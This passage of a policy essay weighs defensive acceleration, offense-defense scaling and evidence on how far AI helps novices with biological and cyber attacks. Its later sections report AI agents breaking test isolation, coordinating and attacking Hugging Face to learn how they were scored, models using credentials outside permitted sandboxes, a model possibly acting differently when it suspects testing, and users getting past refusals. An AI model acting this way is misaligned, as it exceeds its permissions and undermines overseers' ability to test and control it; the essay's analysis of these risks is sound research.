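Defence would also do little harm if the danger were imaginary, and it doesn't require society to know who the attackers are or what they want.

Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple instructions that could cause catastrophic damage. He now thinks that whether such recipes exist depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics and the available technology, though he once thought only physics and technology mattered. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. Fire is much easier to deal with in a city that has fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes.

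Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole planet alight. (He has done only basic checks on the chemistry.) The same spark would do nothing on an ordinary beach. The example supports defence, because changing the surroundings can make a dangerous act harmless. But it also suggests that a society may not know how flammable its surroundings are. Nielsen suspects there are ways out of a vulnerable world besides the Panopticon, though he isn't yet sure which is the most promising.

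Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, calls his proposal "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He introduced it in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants inventors to favour technologies that protect people over those that help attackers, without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects that when it is hard, a period of conflict will end with the strongest party in charge.

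He rejects Bostrom's freedom tags because the authorities can themselves be dangerous. For example, he says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is disputed, but his general point doesn't depend on it.

Nielsen says that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to make markets provide enough protection. Suppose an air filter costs a café owner $100 and is worth $60 to him and $80 to his customers, who don't know which cafés have filters. He won't buy it, although it is worth $140 in total. A subsidy of more than $40 would change his mind. Nielsen also suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties. Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and does catastrophic harm with it, which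 would give them a reason to secure it.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Better technology can help attackers as well as defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains when both increase their investment. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender each search a computer system for flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that he finds and the defender misses. If the system has N flaws and each side finds n of them at random, the attacker can expect to have n × (N − n)/N usable flaws.

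If there are ten flaws in total, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, and 2.5 when each finds five. The expected number falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when both find all ten. Growing investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern will occur if four conditions hold:

- An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully protected.
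- The defender can eventually protect every point.
- Until then, the attacker can find gaps.
- Success at one point does significant harm, and failure at every point does almost none.

France's Maginot Line illustrates the problem of gaps. The French fortified part of their eastern border but didn't extend the fortifications along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940. If both sides had invested twice as much, that might have favoured France.

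Missile defence is probably an exception. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. If the enemy fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If the enemy fires 1,000, about 100 get through, even though the ship has fired 100 times as many interceptors. The ship probably can't protect itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

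The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that research on offence and defence mostly contradicts defensive acceleration. It argues that technologies don't inherently favour one side and that peace comes more from statecraft than from inventions. It also argues that anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilizing. A state that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. But the essay does describe some defensive acceleration as promising, especially in biotechnology, if people pursue it carefully and on a large enough scale. An air filter threatens nobody, although a country that protected only its own people might become less afraid of using biological weapons abroad.

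### Protection against airborne disease

Buterin imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Most people rely on filtered and well-ventilated indoor air, and pocket testers can detect the virus from a single breath. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the pandemic is over in two months.

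This is fiction, but arithmetic shows how it could work. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58 new cases. If masks and staying at home reduce transmission by a further 40 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure has to be close to perfect. The same measures would help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, and a false alarm would not send anyone to prison.

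Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but for pathogens their second condition, that the defender can protect every point, is the doubtful one. Someone who designs a pathogen might be able to make it more contagious. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures would reduce that only to three, and the disease would spread as fast as the first one without any protection. The attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads by touch, or release one where few buildings have filters. Defence would still reduce D in the formula, because some attackers would lack the skill to get round it, but it would probably have to be combined with screening and vaccines.

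### Weapons with no affordable defence

Bostrom includes air filtration among the protective technologies that funders could favour. But he argues against relying on defence, because some weapons may have no affordable defence, however far technology advances. If one of those weapons were also easy to make, the world would be permanently vulnerable.

Easy nukes may be such a case. Nielsen calculates that an American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power, in 2023 dollars and excluding upkeep. It is hard to imagine making a city blast-proof for a similar price. A missile shield would not stop a bomb that somebody built in a kitchen in the city centre. People could spread out into villages so that no single bomb killed many of them, but that would mean giving up cities.

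For a weapon like this, D stays close to 1, and premise (4) is nearly right. Once people have the means, society can rely only on satisfaction and control, although it would still do better to use both.

### Slowing selected technologies

Society could also try to keep N, the number of holders, from growing. Bostrom argues for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He doesn't think society should stop all technological progress, which would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Besides laser isotope separation, he would avoid work on biological weapons and on any method of changing the climate that one person could use alone. He also doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants,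 justify giving more people the ability to misuse it.

A common objection is that if one scientist doesn't invent something, another will. Bostrom replies that each scientist's work must have some effect on when the invention arrives, or it would be a waste of effort. Timing matters even if the invention is inevitable, because a defence might arrive first or soon after. At the rate of one catastrophe a year without a defence, shortening the gap between weapon and defence by a month avoids about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

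Buterin is more sceptical about slowing down. He accepts that it has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but he thinks it can't work forever, because whoever cheats will get ahead. He also thinks that delaying useful technology does great harm. Even so, he would support a temporary pause for AI if legal liability weren't enough. To make this possible, governments would develop the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

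One way to make a pause possible would be to build industrial AI hardware so that it stopped working unless three international bodies approved its use every week. The same approval would cover every device, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or country. The pause would be a form of control, but it would apply to data centres and not to ordinary people's laptops. Like the controls on plutonium, it would work only while the thing it controlled remained difficult to make.

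## How far AI has raised the number of holders

Pausing AI would make the most sense if AI were rapidly increasing N, the number of holders. An AI system can replace some of the money, skill or colleagues that an attack used to require, so that more people can carry one out. How much it replaces depends on the weapon. Someone who wants to spread a disease still has to grow the pathogen, but software can do nearly all the work of attacking computers.

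### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves laboratory biology. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, including three core ones, that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

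Only four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with some of the work. When the task was to keep cells alive, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

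The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

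Modest help with each task can also compound. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks has a 12.5 per cent chance of completing all three. If help raises each chance to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises to 34 per cent.

If all 8,000 people in Bostrom's guess at the apocalyptic residual had the same laboratory and eight weeks as the participants in Hong and colleagues' study, and succeeded as often as those who used only the internet, about 530 would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on the core tasks together about 1.3 times as likely, which would raise the number to about 700, or to about 1,240 at the top of their range.

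But making a weapon requires much more than completing these tasks. The trial provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into one project. It therefore tested whether AI can replace skill, but hardly tested whether it can make up for a lack of money or access.

### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. A better model could help much more if the participants failed because the AI gave them bad advice, but it might not if they failed because they were clumsy.

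In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, looked for the answer in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. SecureBio did the analysis with the research institute RAND. They focused on one of the three core tasks, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials chose correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) completed the task, so most of them appeared to have failed in the lab work.

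According to their notebooks, many participants had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 started the laboratory work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41 per cent. If all 60 had started with such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice seems to explain a good part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

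Their colleagues at SecureBio also think that people exaggerate how hard it is to learn laboratory work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) separate basic skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills.

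The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, but only one in 15 completed all three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The difference between 4.16 and 1.4 is the best evidence that physical work is still a bottleneck, although the two studies used different people, tasks and models.

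AI advice costs little. The heaviest AI user in the laboratory trial went through about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $56 at the standard price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Equipping a laboratory costs far more, and AI has done little to lower that cost.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic publishes a "system card" for each new Claude model, describing its abilities and risks. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could help people make existing weapons, while one at the higher threshold, CB-2, could help them make new ones, which would otherwise require rare experts.

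Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the CB-2 threshold. The company called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for its previous models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusions about both thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

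Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, the company asked teams of specialists to use it on difficult biological problems. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were and struggled to tell which technical details mattered.

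All of these findings come from the developer. A company may have a reason to understate a model's dangers in order to sell it, or to exaggerate them in order to seem powerful or responsible. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that tests like these would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

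### Whom AI helps

These results point to experts and organizations more than to lone amateurs. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the people Anthropic blocked in September were scientists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, reports five such cases and says some of the users found ways around the model's restrictions after it refused to help. The scientists' intentions are unclear, because legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics.

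Digi24 also quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who says AI used in this way amplifies expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. If she is right, N will grow much more slowly than premise (1) suggests, because few people have that expertise.

Who gets help from AI may matter more than how much help they get, because long training filters out many of the people who want destruction. In an earlier example, attacks became more than 500 times as common when the means of attack spread from 180,000 trained biologists to 10 million people with less training. An AI that made every virologist twice as productive might therefore be less dangerous than one that made 10 million beginners barely competent.

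AI might also greatly help well-resourced groups, such as states with secret weapons programmes. This would make the world more dangerous, but it would not create the problem of a million holders, because there are few such states and other governments can threaten them, inspect them or make deals with them.

There are some signs of interest from amateurs. Last year, Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others were suspected of using chatbots to learn about a poison, although Digi24 reports that nobody knows whether the answers helped. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, has warned that AI could make biological weapons easier for terrorists to get. His warning deserves attention because of his position, but the public can't see the evidence behind it.

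### Attacks on computers

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so one might expect AI to help novices more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to test this. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had AI.

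Most of the differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder challenges. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the first few questions, so AI may have helped them mainly by getting them started and giving them a reason to continue. Half of those with AI also had requests refused, which slowed them down.

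This trial, too, used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published software flaws. It found 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Both are developers' claims about their own models, and neither shows what a novice could do with one. But the models can now do much more of the work themselves, so a novice's lack of skill matters less.

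More hackers means more holders only if each can do enough damage. American ransomware victims paid about $734 million in 2024. If the worldwide damage from all cyberattacks were 1,000 times that, it would still be less than 1 per cent of world output. To reach Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, it would have to grow about 76-fold from there, to half of world output, and stay at that level for more than ten years.

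An attacker could kill many people by cutting off a whole country's electricity or water, but to devastate civilization he would have to do this to many countries at once and prevent repairs for years. Unlike the deaths in a pandemic, some of the damage from a cyberattack can be reversed, as when a company restores its files from a backup. Most cyberattacks therefore resemble a very small version of the bomb that destroys one city. They could add up to a catastrophe only if there were an enormous number of them, or if one attack spread through systems that everyone uses.

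Defenders can use the same AI models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for software flaws, better tools favour the defender once both sides can find most of the flaws. If each side finds 81.3 per cent, the attacker can use about 15 per cent of all flaws, and if each finds 89.6 per cent, the attacker can use about 9 per cent. Real software is more complicated, because new flaws are harder to find than known ones and a hospital may take months to install a repair. But there is some sign of the same pattern at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One of its engineers told Anthropic that each round of checking with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

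Hacking may be more dangerous as a way to steal dangerous technology or research than as a weapon itself. Someone who stole a restricted AI model, or a laboratory's unpublished research on a pathogen, could become a holder without the skill to produce either.

### Behind the companies' restrictions

The public can't freely use the strongest of these abilities. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone but blocks most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks. Claude Mythos has looser restrictions, and organizations have to apply to use it. OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use Astra's full hacking abilities.

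For now, controlling these abilities involves only a few parties. A government that wants to restrict them can talk to a handful of companies and may act quickly, whereas no government could take a dangerous skill away from a million trained people in a few days. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, after an American export-control order. Anthropic had published their system card only three days earlier.

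The restrictions can fail, however. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that the company revised its earlier, more favourable assessment. Nobody has shown that a contractor misused the models, but the company did not notice for most of a year that one of its main protections was missing.

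Companies also have reasons to loosen their restrictions. In June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. By November, a wider range of organizations could apply for its successor. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says this makes the model no less safe, which may be true, since many of the blocked requests were probably harmless. But each time the company expands access, it has to trust or monitor more people.

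AI can also weaken the protection that comes from needing accomplices. Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" require a team of five, and each extra member might go to the police. If AI could do the work of the other four, 8,000 willing people could each act without having to find accomplices or tell anyone their plans. At present this could apply only to work on a computer. A company that runs the AI can partly restore the protection by watching for suspicious requests and reporting them, but not when someone runs the AI on his own hardware.

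### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' "weights", the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

One recent example is Beam, which Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduced in November. In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over kinds of harm. These safeguards protect the public from people who use Beam without modifying it, but not from someone who retrains it. Beam has 501 billion weights, too many to run on an ordinary laptop, but people can rent the necessary hardware.

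The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, considers this one of the main routes to disaster. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that unless governments intervene, developers will release highly capable open models, which would "drastically increase" the danger from malicious people. They are also pessimistic about defence, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

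How long the companies' restrictions matter depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag in months. If it is six months, an ability that Anthropic or OpenAI restricts to verified users in January will be available to everyone in July.

Open models catching up with today's best closed model is worrying only if that model could help a novice cause a catastrophe. We can use the lag to estimate when they will catch up, but not whether the closed model is that dangerous. If the lag was shorter than about 15 months, then by November 2026 people could already download models as good as those in the laboratory trial, which hardly helped anyone complete the core tasks. Reflection AI ran its own small trial and found no material benefit to novices in biology from Beam or from Kimi K3, another open model. This finding also comes from a developer, and a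 small trial could easily miss a modest effect.

Researchers often estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones from tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, but the lag in other skills may be different. An open model might match a closed one on those tests and still do much worse on questions about viruses, particularly if its developer removed material about them from the training data. Someone could also retrain an open model on biology, which might make its lag there smaller than its general lag.

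The lag is still useful as a measure of warning time. Suppose a company found in January 2027 that its new model could help novices make a known biological weapon. With a lag of six months, an open model could do the same by July. The new American rules on DNA screening take full effect only in October, which would leave a gap of three months unless they were brought forward. Even after October, the rules would not cover some buyers.

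Bargaining would change most abruptly when a company releases a model for download. Before the release, a government can negotiate with the company. Afterwards, it would face everyone who had downloaded the model, and it wouldn't know who they were.

### AI agents as holders

So far AI has been a tool that people use, but AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision, might themselves become holders.

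In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a later report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them.

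No person decided to attack Hugging Face, so a plan to bargain only with people would have missed the attackers, though philosophers may disagree about whether an AI agent makes its own decisions, as a holder does. But breaking into one company isn't a catastrophe. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, bought biological materials or done unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent. So the agents at OpenAI could act without anyone's instruction, but they weren't holders.

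If agents did gain the ability, counting them would be difficult, because Sotos's model treats each holder as acting independently and copies of one AI model are likely to behave alike. A thousand copies might add almost nothing to the danger if the model is safe, or all attack together if it is unsafe. The 700 agents were not independent in any case, because they were exchanging messages.

Developers have one advantage over governments, because they can retrain a model, while nobody knows how to make a nihilist less dangerous. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios on a deliberately weakened computer system, and the models could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the permitted area in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The rate fell about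 twelvefold in about five months.

The result may be less impressive than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. The trend isn't the same at every company. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which Astra, with its hacking safeguards off, had the opportunity to attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. It did so successfully in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

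Even perfect test results would not show that such agents were safe. If 1,200 independent agents could each cause a catastrophe, each would have to do so less than once in 12 million years to meet the target of 1 per cent per century. A model that passed all 1,800 scenarios might still fail as often as once in 600. Developers would have to make sure that agents lacked the means to cause a catastrophe, which is again a form of control, but over data centres rather than people.

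### Fast progress or physical bottlenecks

People who think AI is quickly giving individuals the power of mass destruction can point to how fast the models have improved. Newer models have largely stopped making the mistakes that misled novices in 2025, specialists get more help from each new model, and OpenAI has given a model its highest rating for cyber risk. On this view, the laboratory trial is already out of date, and waiting for a better one wastes time governments could use to prepare.

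Sceptics can reply that advice was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, money and materials but failed to kill anyone with anthrax. Making a biological weapon takes equipment, materials, practice and time, none of which AI supplies. Even specialists using the newest Claude model have not produced a plan that graders thought very feasible.

Both sides are partly right, because AI has progressed at different rates in different domains. It has made hacking much easier and the theory of biology easier too, but a hacker is still unlikely to devastate civilization, and a novice in biology still has to do the practical work. The evidence doesn't show that AI has created very many holders, but it suggests that skill is becoming a weaker barrier, which leaves society more dependent on restricting materials and equipment.

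A larger laboratory trial with 2026 models would do most to settle the disagreement. It would need several hundred people in each group, including some with a little laboratory experience, who may be better at using advice. Participants should also plan a whole project and obtain harmless materials for it. If AI still made little difference, the case for a physical bottleneck would be much stronger. If it doubled or tripled the number who finished, the sceptics would have to base their case on the remaining controls.

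Automated laboratories could raise the number of holders even if novices got no better at lab work. If customers could send instructions over the internet and have machines do the experiments, biology would become more like computing. The main obstacle would then be the laboratory's checks on its customers, as it is now at companies that sell DNA.

For hacking, the number of attacks matters less than how bad the worst ones are and how long recovery takes. A thousand more ransomware gangs would be expensive, but a single attack that cut off a country's electricity for months would show that individuals were getting much closer to being able to cause mass destruction.
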